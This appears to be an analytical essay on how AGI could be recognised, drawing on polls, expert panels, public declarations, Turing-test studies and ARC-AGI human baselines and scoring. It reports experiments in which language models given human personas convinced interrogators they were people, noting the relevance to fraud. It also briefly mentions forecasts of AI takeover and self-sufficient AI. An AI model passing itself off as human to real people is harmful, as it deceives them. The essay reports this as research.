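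By the autumn of 2026, national polls focused on what people wanted done about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 US adults in which most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. People can hold any of these views without deciding whether AGI has arrived.

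### Letting a panel decide

A panel of experts avoids some of these problems because its members know the term, have usually used the systems and can read the technical evidence. The panel still needs a rule for turning their opinions into a verdict.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked how likely it was that most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80 percent and, assuming that it does happen, expected it in 2050. This has the form of a usage standard, because whether AGI has arrived depends on what most of the panel says. But the institute also gives the panelists a definition, under which AGI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical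 occupation. They therefore judge whether a system fits that definition, not what the word should mean.

No human could meet the definition, because it covers whole professions and requires success in all of them. An accountant who is better than nine in ten accountants is not also better than nine in ten lawyers, translators and programmers. This helps to explain why the panel expects AGI in 2050 while others think it is already here.

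Using the panel's agreement as the criterion also adds a delay. A forecaster must predict both when such a system will exist and how long most of the panel will take to accept it. Nobody will have tested it in every occupation, so cautious members may remain unconvinced for years. The delay matters little to a forecast about the middle of the century but could matter a great deal to a contract.

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft put its panel of experts in that position. Before that, OpenAI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI itself, so the panel protected Microsoft from a partner with a motive to declare early. But the announcement gave no definition for the panel to apply and did not say who would sit on it. The three specialists Musser interviewed in September 2026 each had a different criterion for AGI, so if the panel has no definition,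 the choice of its members could decide its verdict.

Chance alone can make a small panel unreliable. Suppose that 40 percent of the researchers in a field think a system is AGI, and that seven of them, chosen at random, vote on it. The probability that at least four say yes, confirming a claim that most of the field rejects, is the sum of C(7, *k*) × 0.4*ᵏ* × 0.6⁷⁻*ᵏ* for *k* from 4 to 7, or about 29 percent. With 101 members, the probability that a majority says yes falls to about 2 percent. A larger panel would not correct for bias if the people choosing its members favoured one side.

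### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Some individuals have declared on their own judgment that AGI has arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen did so on his blog in April 2025, on the day OpenAI released its o3 model. He dismissed benchmarks and named no test, but suggested that readers ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This is a fair challenge to people who expected AGI to be a very good conversationalist. It is a weaker one to people who expected AGI to hold a job, because asking questions doesn't show whether a system can do that. Cowen is an academic and was not selling the model, though he was well known for his enthusiasm about AI.

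Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Unlike Cowen, Ball used a published standard. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, replied in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Opus 4.5 did not meet that definition, because it could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

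One such failure can't refute Ball, since OpenAI's definition covers most valuable work, not all of it. Cotra makes a better argument in a footnote. She says AI agents lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at one-off tasks. That weakness would affect a large share of jobs. But neither she nor Ball had a measurement of how much valuable work the model could do better than people, so agreeing on a definition did not settle the question.

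Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI" and did not think it worth much of a fight. She grants that people have built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", but she would rather forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. If she is right, asking people whether we have AGI would misclassify some of them on the disagreement that matters most to her, because those readiest to say yes may expect the least AI progress over the next ten years.

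Cotra works on AI takeover, so a milestone linked to human extinction suits her purposes, but it wouldn't help an employer decide whether to hire bookkeepers next year.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, and after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September he said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already called the release the start of "the AGI era". He said that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and that he personally thought "we're there". Both men know a great deal about AI, but they also benefit if customers and investors believe them, because Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run such models and OpenAI sells Astra. Brockman was also giving a personal opinion. The October 2025 agreement had made the panel's work depend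 on a declaration by OpenAI, which is a more formal step than a remark in an interview.

The AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, examined these two September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It noted that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to measures of how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. For some of these, nobody had tested Astra directly, and for the imitation game the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

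The available scores were uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on a test called AutomationBench. People can cite the mathematics score to argue that AGI is here, or the AutomationBench score to argue that it isn't, but neither comes with a human baseline. Almost no one could match the mathematics score, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a person would do.

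AGI Society also points out that people who judge a company by its announcements may credit one model with everything the company's models can do, and so judge a system that doesn't exist. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and check it. The proof may reveal a lot about OpenAI's progress, but it isn't Astra's achievement.

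Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. ARC Prize could have used these scores to support Brockman, but it cautioned that even saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The foundation has an interest in saying this, because it builds unsolved tests and needs something left to solve. But it could also have gained a lot of attention by announcing that it had found the first AGI with its benchmark.

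Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and the two agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They had also bet on how AI would do at the tasks by the end of 2027, so Marcus stood to lose money and some reputation if AI succeeded by then. But he had committed to the criteria long before Astra existed, so Huang could not accuse him of inventing them to exclude it.

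Ordinary people cannot do these tasks. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Someone who managed the other seven would still need one of these to reach the eight needed to pass, so the human pass rate must be very close to zero.

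## Turing tests, and how often humans fail them

People who answer a poll about AI know the question is about AI, and many have never used a leading model. A Turing test also relies on ordinary people's judgment, but they judge a conversation they have taken part in. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with one or two witnesses and then decides who is human. The interrogator isn't told whether a witness is a machine, so a well-known brand can't sway the verdict, and the experimenter can check whether the verdict was right.

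Turing thought it absurd to settle by poll whether machines think. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century, computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of telling the players apart correctly after five minutes of questions. Interrogators would then be wrong at least 30 percent of the time, and some later writers took 30 percent as the score a machine needs. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) call that figure arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant his prediction as a definition of success. The standard in his paper was how often interrogators are wrong when a man pretends to be a woman, and he gave no figure for that.

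### One witness at a time

In the simpler design, each interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it was a person or a machine. For their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a fifth were witnesses, who had to persuade an interrogator that they were human. Each of the others had one five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Jones and Bergen prompted both GPT models to play a young person who wrote short messages, used slang, made some spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

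Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 percent and ELIZA in 22 percent. They judged the real people to be human in only 67 percent. One interrogator was completely confident that a person was an AI, because the replies were slow and the person wouldn't say where they grew up.

Other one-witness studies have found similar pass rates for humans. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an earlier online test with the general public, humans passed 66 percent of the time. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), undergraduates recognised real people 71 percent of the time when they held the conversation themselves and 73 percent when they read a transcript of someone else's. Speech may not help much either. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, judges were right about roughly 70 percent of the conversations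 between humans.

Jones and Bergen think that how often people pass a Turing test depends on what people expect from AI. People are easy to recognise when machines converse badly, but interrogators who have learned to expect more from machines will mistake more people for machines. If so, a person's chance of passing can fall from one year to the next without the person changing.

These figures also don't show how many people would pass a longer series of games, because each human witness in the 2024 study faced only one interrogator. A score of 67 percent could mean that every witness would persuade two interrogators out of three, or that two-thirds of the witnesses would persuade everybody and the rest nobody. With a pass mark of 80 percent, nobody would pass in the first case and two-thirds would pass in the second. The truth probably lies between these cases, since verdicts depend partly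 on the judge. The students who read transcripts for Rathi and colleagues agreed with the original interrogator only 68 percent of the time.

Whether GPT-4 passed depends on whether it is compared with chance or with humans. Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 as a machine, while they did much better than chance with ELIZA. But interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 13 percentage points less often than they did actual humans, a statistically significant difference.

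### A human and a machine side by side

In Turing's own design, the interrogator talks to two witnesses, a person and a machine, at the same time and must pick the person. This is usually harder for the machine than a test with one witness, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a human and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. The two success rates must add up to 100 percent, since the person fails whenever the machine succeeds.

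Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report two such studies, first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific participants. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as witness. All the language models received a prompt with the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

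The results below combine both groups, for a total of 1,023 games.

| Machine witness | Interrogator picked the machine | Interrogator picked the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

The human witnesses in every row came from the same pool, but their success rate ranged from 27 to 79 percent depending on the machine they faced. This design therefore can't produce a single human pass rate to use as a baseline. A person who usually passes against weak chatbots may usually fail two years later, when the chatbots have improved.

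ELIZA is in the table as a control. A machine passes when interrogators can't tell it from a human, so careless interrogators would let anything pass. ELIZA's low score shows that most of them were paying attention. Some of those who picked it as the human explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. ELIZA also shows how low a 30 percent pass mark would be. Prolific participants picked it as the human in 27 percent of 73 games, which is statistically indistinguishable from 30 percent.

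GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, but a machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score 50. An interrogator who always chose the witness that seemed less human would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine almost three times out of four. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, in one sense, a machine that does significantly better than people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have scored as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

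Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59 percent of games, Llama in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. Llama had scored 65 percent among Prolific participants in the five-minute games. The extra time may have helped interrogators, but with about 150 games in each sample, the drop could also be chance.

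Older models had done much worse against a human competitor. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in earlier three-party tests identified the language model more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo did not pass the test in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which had no time limit.

### Different judges, different results

The students were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. Prolific participants picked Llama with its persona over the real person in 65 percent of games, while students did so in only 45 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because students share more common ground and can ask each other about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The interrogators' age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots made no consistent difference.

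Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of these conversations to software judges. The human interrogators had picked the real person in 54.6 percent of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, in 89 percent. The software judges may have had an advantage, because they came out later than the models they were judging and may have been trained on similar text. Still, the transcripts evidently contained differences that the human interrogators missed. But GPTZero picked the person over ELIZA only 59 percent of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 never mistook ELIZA for a human.

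In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse than in the American studies, because it would have been trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They ran 36 games in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own persona prompt. In their final verdicts, judges picked the real person as the human in 17 games and the model in 16, and were undecided in three.

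The judges' favourite clue, colloquial Finnish, misled them. In 23 exchanges, a judge explicitly cited it as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were correct. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer.

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is lenient for a study of 36 games, because the result is also compatible with judges who would be right more than 60 percent of the time over many more games. The study also did not include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to show that these judges could detect a machine. The finding about colloquial language is more convincing, because the errors ran so heavily in one direction.

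### A test of being normal

The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest for chatbots, held its first competition in Boston in 1991. Judges there repeatedly mistook one of the human participants for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. The program that won that year misled judges partly by imitating human typing errors, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning. The contest ran until 2020, and no system was ever declared to have passed.

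Kabbach (2025) retells the Shakespeare case in *Normality and the Turing Test* and argues that the test measures how closely a witness resembles a normal member of some group. His argument has two parts, based on two meanings of "normal".

In the first sense, "normal" means the opposite of "exceptional". Turing reportedly told colleagues in 1943 that he wanted only a "mediocre brain", like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. In his 1950 paper, he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would give it away. Kabbach distinguishes this aim from what he calls artificial smartness, which means making machines as correct and capable as possible. Companies mostly want artificial smartness, since few customers would pay for a machine that can't spell. Kabbach therefore thinks models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass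 the Turing test, although developers could train them to make the kinds of mistakes people make.

GPT-4.5's scores with and without the persona support much of this. It lost to people when its prompt only told it to seem human, and beat them easily when the prompt described an ordinary young person. Kabbach also expected that working out which mistakes are normal would be a serious scientific challenge, but a written prompt was enough for conversations of up to fifteen minutes, and in Finland the model wrote its own prompt.

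The second meaning is statistical. Kabbach argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is the result of averaging many people's verdicts, not a particular person. Each judge reports what seems normal to them, so the average describes what seems normal to that group. A test that uses San Diego students as both judges and witnesses therefore measures resemblance to a San Diego student. The result doesn't mean much unless judges and witnesses have roughly the same idea of normal behaviour. An experimenter can't guarantee that they do, because the conversation can be about anything.

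If Kabbach is right, whoever chooses the judges and witnesses largely decides the result. Sociologists have used the same game to study whether people can pass as members of groups they don't belong to. Segersven and Henttonen cite a study in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as majority Finns. In another study, among rock climbers, a language model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't discuss fear convincingly. The Finnish Somalis didn't lack intelligence, and the model's failure is weak evidence about its abilities outside climbing. Kabbach accordingly treats passing as, at most, a sufficient sign of intelligence. Requiring it would be like saying that only English speakers have a capacity for language.

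### Seeming human and being capable

Turing tests show that, under the tested conditions, people often can't tell certain models from a human stranger. This matters for fraud, online discussion and any job that consists of short written exchanges. The tests don't show that people would call these models AGI, because an interrogator who took GPT-4.5 for a person might have described its intelligence quite differently after learning that it was a machine.

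Turing tests are much weaker evidence about ability, partly because interrogators seldom test it. In the five-minute side-by-side games, 61 percent of conversations included small talk and only 12 percent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for picking it as the human. *Learning to Play* points out that some human behaviour is unintelligent, and some intelligent behaviour, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly, isn't humanlike.

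The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's knowledge. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't explain a pass in the side-by-side design, because the machine has to seem more human than half of its human competitors. But if judges reward slang and small errors, a machine can beat real people by producing more of them, as the Finnish results suggest. Holding a coherent conversation for fifteen minutes takes an ability that ELIZA lacks, but a model with that ability can still be unable to do a bookkeeper's job.

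### Replacing conversation with days of work

Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, proposed the Turing-AGI Test to address that gap in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days and that the subject doesn't see in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

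The judge no longer has to guess who is human, so a machine gains nothing by misspelling words. Keeping the assignment secret also stops developers from tuning a model to a published set of questions, which Ng considers a weakness of most benchmarks. But skilled people would have to do the same days of work for comparison, which would make each trial expensive.

Ng claims that the test matches the public's idea of AGI. He says the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work, so most people would expect a real AGI to pass. He cites no poll, and if only one person in ten knows what the letters stand for, as Todd reports, most people have no settled idea for the test to match. Ng may still be right about what they would say if someone explained the term. But people could expect any AGI to pass without agreeing that anything that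 passes is AGI. A system could run a call centre well and be useless at drafting contracts, and Ng's own definition, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, requires far more than success at one assignment.

He doesn't say what share of people would pass, and the share depends on the assignment. If "a skilled human" means the median worker in an occupation, about half the people who do that job would pass. Many other adults might learn call-centre work well enough to pass in a few days, but very few could learn to read X-rays that quickly.

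The share would fall further if the judge could choose any job. Suppose the judge picks at random from 20 occupations, five of which a newcomer can learn during the test, and a typical person works in one of the other 15. That person has an even chance of matching the median worker in their own occupation and in each of the five learnable ones, and no chance in the rest. Their overall chance of passing is (6 × 0.5) / 20, or 15 percent. A judge could raise that figure by choosing only jobs that newcomers can learn quickly, but then passing would be weaker evidence that a system can do most knowledge work.

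## How many people solve the ARC-AGI puzzles

In the ARC-AGI series, people and machines try the same unfamiliar puzzles and can be scored independently. In a Turing test, interrogators mostly chat, and a person's chance of passing depends on the machine they compete against. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more.

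### Puzzles meant to be easy for people

In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, defined AGI in two ways. The first is an artificial system that learns as efficiently as a human. The second is that AGI has arrived when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI can't. By the second definition, AGI isn't here yet if there is even one kind of puzzle that people solve and machines don't. Solving every existing puzzle doesn't prove that a machine is AGI, because someone may still find a new kind that it can't solve.

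Kamradt used the phrase "humans can do" loosely. He said the average human can do the foundation's tasks, but also that the average person scored 66 percent on version 2. Both statements can be true only if doing about two-thirds of the tasks counts as being able to do them.

Versions 1 and 2 have the same format. The test-taker usually sees two to five pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after an unexplained change. They must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new example. In one version 2 task, this means cropping the picture to a frame, resizing the coloured shapes and fitting each one into the hole that matches it. The tasks require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, not language or facts about the world.

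Version 3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections in a mirror line, and the player wins a level by covering all the yellow targets.

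### Average scores on versions 1 and 2

Two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97 and 98 percent. Ordinary participants scored much lower in later trials. For *H-ARC*, researchers at New York University recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Most participants received five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. On average, they solved 76.2 percent of the training tasks and 64.2 percent of the harder evaluation tasks. They solved only 47.8 percent of the evaluation tasks on their first attempt.

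People differed far more than these averages suggest. If everyone had had the same 64.2 percent chance of solving each evaluation task, about 11 percent of participants would have solved all five and fewer than 1 percent would have solved none. In fact, 33.8 percent solved every task they tried and 16.7 percent solved none. About a quarter of the participants left early, which inflates both figures. But even if everyone who left early had solved all or none of their tasks, too many of the remaining participants would be at the extremes for chance to explain. Version 1 was evidently easy for a large minority of people, while others couldn't solve the tasks or didn't try very hard.

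The foundation ran its own trials for version 2. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they got right. Some tasks had more than one grid to complete. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least one of its grids within their first two attempts. It then had two outside testers complete every task in the evaluation sets.

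Several figures for average human performance come from these trials:

| What it counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts at a grid, including tasks the foundation later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at a grid, after the foundation had selected the tasks | 66% |
| The average of each selected task's success rate | 75% |

The average by task gives every task equal weight, while the other two figures give more weight to tasks with many attempts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average for "typical humans off the street" at 60 percent, probably from an earlier or rounded count. The foundation still describes the test as fully solvable by humans, because every task was solved by at least two people. That standard covers only what a group can solve between them, rather than what each person can solve alone. Kamradt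 told Scientific American that the combined answers of five to ten people would include the right answer to every task.

AI has since overtaken these averages. According to Chollet and colleagues, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent on version 1 in late 2024, or 88 percent with much more computing power, but the o3 that OpenAI later released scored only 3 percent on version 2. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98.5 percent on version 1 and 95.0 percent on version 2. Some of this improvement may come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that leading models have done this, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the series' number code for colours in its reasoning without being told what the numbers meant.

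### The San Francisco trials

While version 3 was in preview, the foundation collected data from people who played three of the games online. It decided not to base the scoring on this data because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, some players might have practised before logging in. Instead, it held sessions three days a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished, and nobody told them that the games were for testing AI. They had one attempt at each game, during which they could restart the current level but not replay earlier ones.

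ARC Prize reports 458 participants. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives 486, with 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The final test keeps 135 of those games. The two participant counts may follow different rules about whom to exclude. For example, ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people skipped quickly between games in search of easy ones. Those people would probably have finished few games, so excluding them makes the remaining group look somewhat more able.

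A few hundred people willing to spend 90 minutes at a San Francisco testing centre may not represent adults in general. ARC Prize replies that participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, and that it did not select anyone for skill. The version 2 trials offer some support, because none of the characteristics participants reported, including mathematical background and experience with programming and puzzles, clearly predicted how well they did. But those participants had volunteered for a paid session, so the result can't show how well people who never volunteer would do. ARC Prize describes the group that tried each game as "a small uncontrolled panel".

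### How many players finished each game

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, the overall solve rate of 42 percent counts all 342 attempts together. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts and pulls this figure down. If each game counts equally, the average solve rate is 45 percent. The range is wide, as these six games show:

| Game | Players | Finished every level | Solve rate |
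|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

In six of the 25 games, more than half of the players finished. In four, exactly half did, and in the other 15, most players failed. The 110 private games are harder.

ARC Prize's claim that version 3 is "100% solvable by humans" is still true in the sense that someone on the panel solved every game. ARC Prize adds that five or more people typically finished a game, which holds for 16 of the public games. But the claim is easy to misread. The newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, says that "humans reliably score >90%", which is about twice the share of public games that players finished.

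Nobody in the trials took the whole test. Participants tried about nine games per session, so one person would have needed around 15 sessions to play all 135. The published table also doesn't link each participant's results across games, so it can't show how many people would have reached a pass mark such as half the games.

Failing to finish a game also doesn't mean that someone couldn't play it. Four of the 12 players who failed bp35 had completed eight of its nine levels. Some players may have run out of time, because staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. The time limit can't explain most failures, though. Across all the candidate games, the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for a successful one, so many people seem to have given up. Giving up was reasonable, since finishing a game added $5 to the more than $100 they would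 receive anyway. With a larger bonus and more time, more people would probably have finished.

### What the two-solver rule lets through

The technical report calls the two-solver rule its minimum "easy for humans" threshold, but a game that only 30 percent of people can finish has about an 85 percent chance of passing with ten random testers. The table gives that chance for other games, along with the testers' expected average solve rate on games that pass.

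| Share of people who can finish the game | Chance that it passes | Average solve rate among testers if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

The solve rates in the last column are too high for the hard games. A game that one person in ten can finish is included only when its testers happen to do unusually well, so a new group of players would usually do worse. For the same reason, the 45 percent average for the public games may be slightly too high, though the effect is small for games that many people can finish.

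A game that fails may also be tested again. The foundation watches recordings to find where players got stuck, and sends the game back to its developer for changes. If 20 percent of people can finish a game and the changes don't make it easier, its chance of passing at least once in two rounds is about 86 percent.

*momom2's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, calls the contrast between 100 percent for humans and less than 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting a study until it gives the desired result. It objects that the foundation chose the games by human success and then reported that success as a finding. ARC Prize answers that being solvable by people is a design requirement. That is a good answer under Kamradt's definition of AGI, because anyone looking for problems that people can do and AI can't has to start with problems that people can do. But it doesn't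 justify treating 100 percent as a typical person's score.

### How the score works

An AI system's score on version 3 isn't the percentage of games it finishes. It also depends on how many moves the system makes compared with people. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI system that plays them, and each level has its own human baseline. If the baseline is *h* moves and the test-taker finishes in *a* moves, the score for the level is

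min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

A test-taker who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A level that the test-taker doesn't finish scores zero. (The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132 percent, but the text puts the maximum at 115.)

The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. The final score is the average across games.

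Suppose a game has six levels. A player who finishes the first five in exactly the baseline number of moves and then gets stuck scores 15/21, or 71 percent. Another player who finishes all six but uses twice the baseline number of moves on each scores only 25 percent.

momom2 sees no reason for squaring the ratio. The foundation says that without it, a system that needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks, which would make it harder to tell systems close to human level from clearly worse ones. It also wants to penalise systems that try moves at random until something works. These are sensible reasons for comparing AI systems with one another, but they make the score a poor measure of how many games people can finish.

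Critics objected that the original baseline, the second-best player on each level, held machines to the standard of unusually good players. ARC Prize also found that luck could affect scores too much. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to match the lowest number of moves. The foundation therefore changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap for a level from 100 to 115 percent, so that a poor result on one level would lower the overall score less. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

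The median leaves out people who never finished the level, because they have no move count to compare. The foundation could have ranked them below everyone who finished, but then any level that fewer than half the players completed would have no baseline, because the median player would have failed it.

As a result, the baseline reflects a more select group as the levels get harder. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished its last level. The foundation uses the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even, so the "median" for that level is the slower of the two. That person is also the second-best player, as is the median of three finishers, so the change of rule made no difference in either case. Five of the 25 public games have a last level that only two or three people finished, and last levels carry the most weight.

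### What OpenAI's 48 percent measures

The estimate that the average human tester scores 48 percent comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI published it in July to explain why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly. With the foundation's harness, the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. The score rose to 38.3 percent, which OpenAI compared with the human average.

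The 48 percent is the testers' average efficiency score on the public games. OpenAI estimated it from the foundation's records of their play. It isn't the share of people who pass or the share of games the average person finishes. It is close to the 45 percent average solve rate partly by coincidence, because players earn some points for games they don't finish and lose points for finishing slowly. It also doesn't directly measure how people do on the harder private games, which the foundation uses for official scores.

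OpenAI gave no calculation, and a low human average made its model look better, but the number is plausible. Reading the foundation's graphs with help from the AI model Claude, momom2 estimated the human average at between 40 and 80 percent. Other researchers can check OpenAI's figure against the public recordings.

Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. Human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, which supports his case for allowing the general settings.

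People also saw the games as coloured pictures, while the official harness gave models grids of text. When Han and colleagues replaced the text with images and changed nothing else, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 47.3 percent, almost the same as OpenAI's estimate of people's score. The text format therefore seems to hold this model back in a bare harness, although the foundation had concluded from earlier tests that format wasn't what held models back. When Han and colleagues gave the model a much richer harness, text worked about as well as images.

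### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In the spring of 2026, leading models scored less than 1 percent on version 3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By the end of July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same set of 55 private games, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

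ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With it, a model can write notes but must select for itself which ones to carry forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. For Astra, those features kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations.

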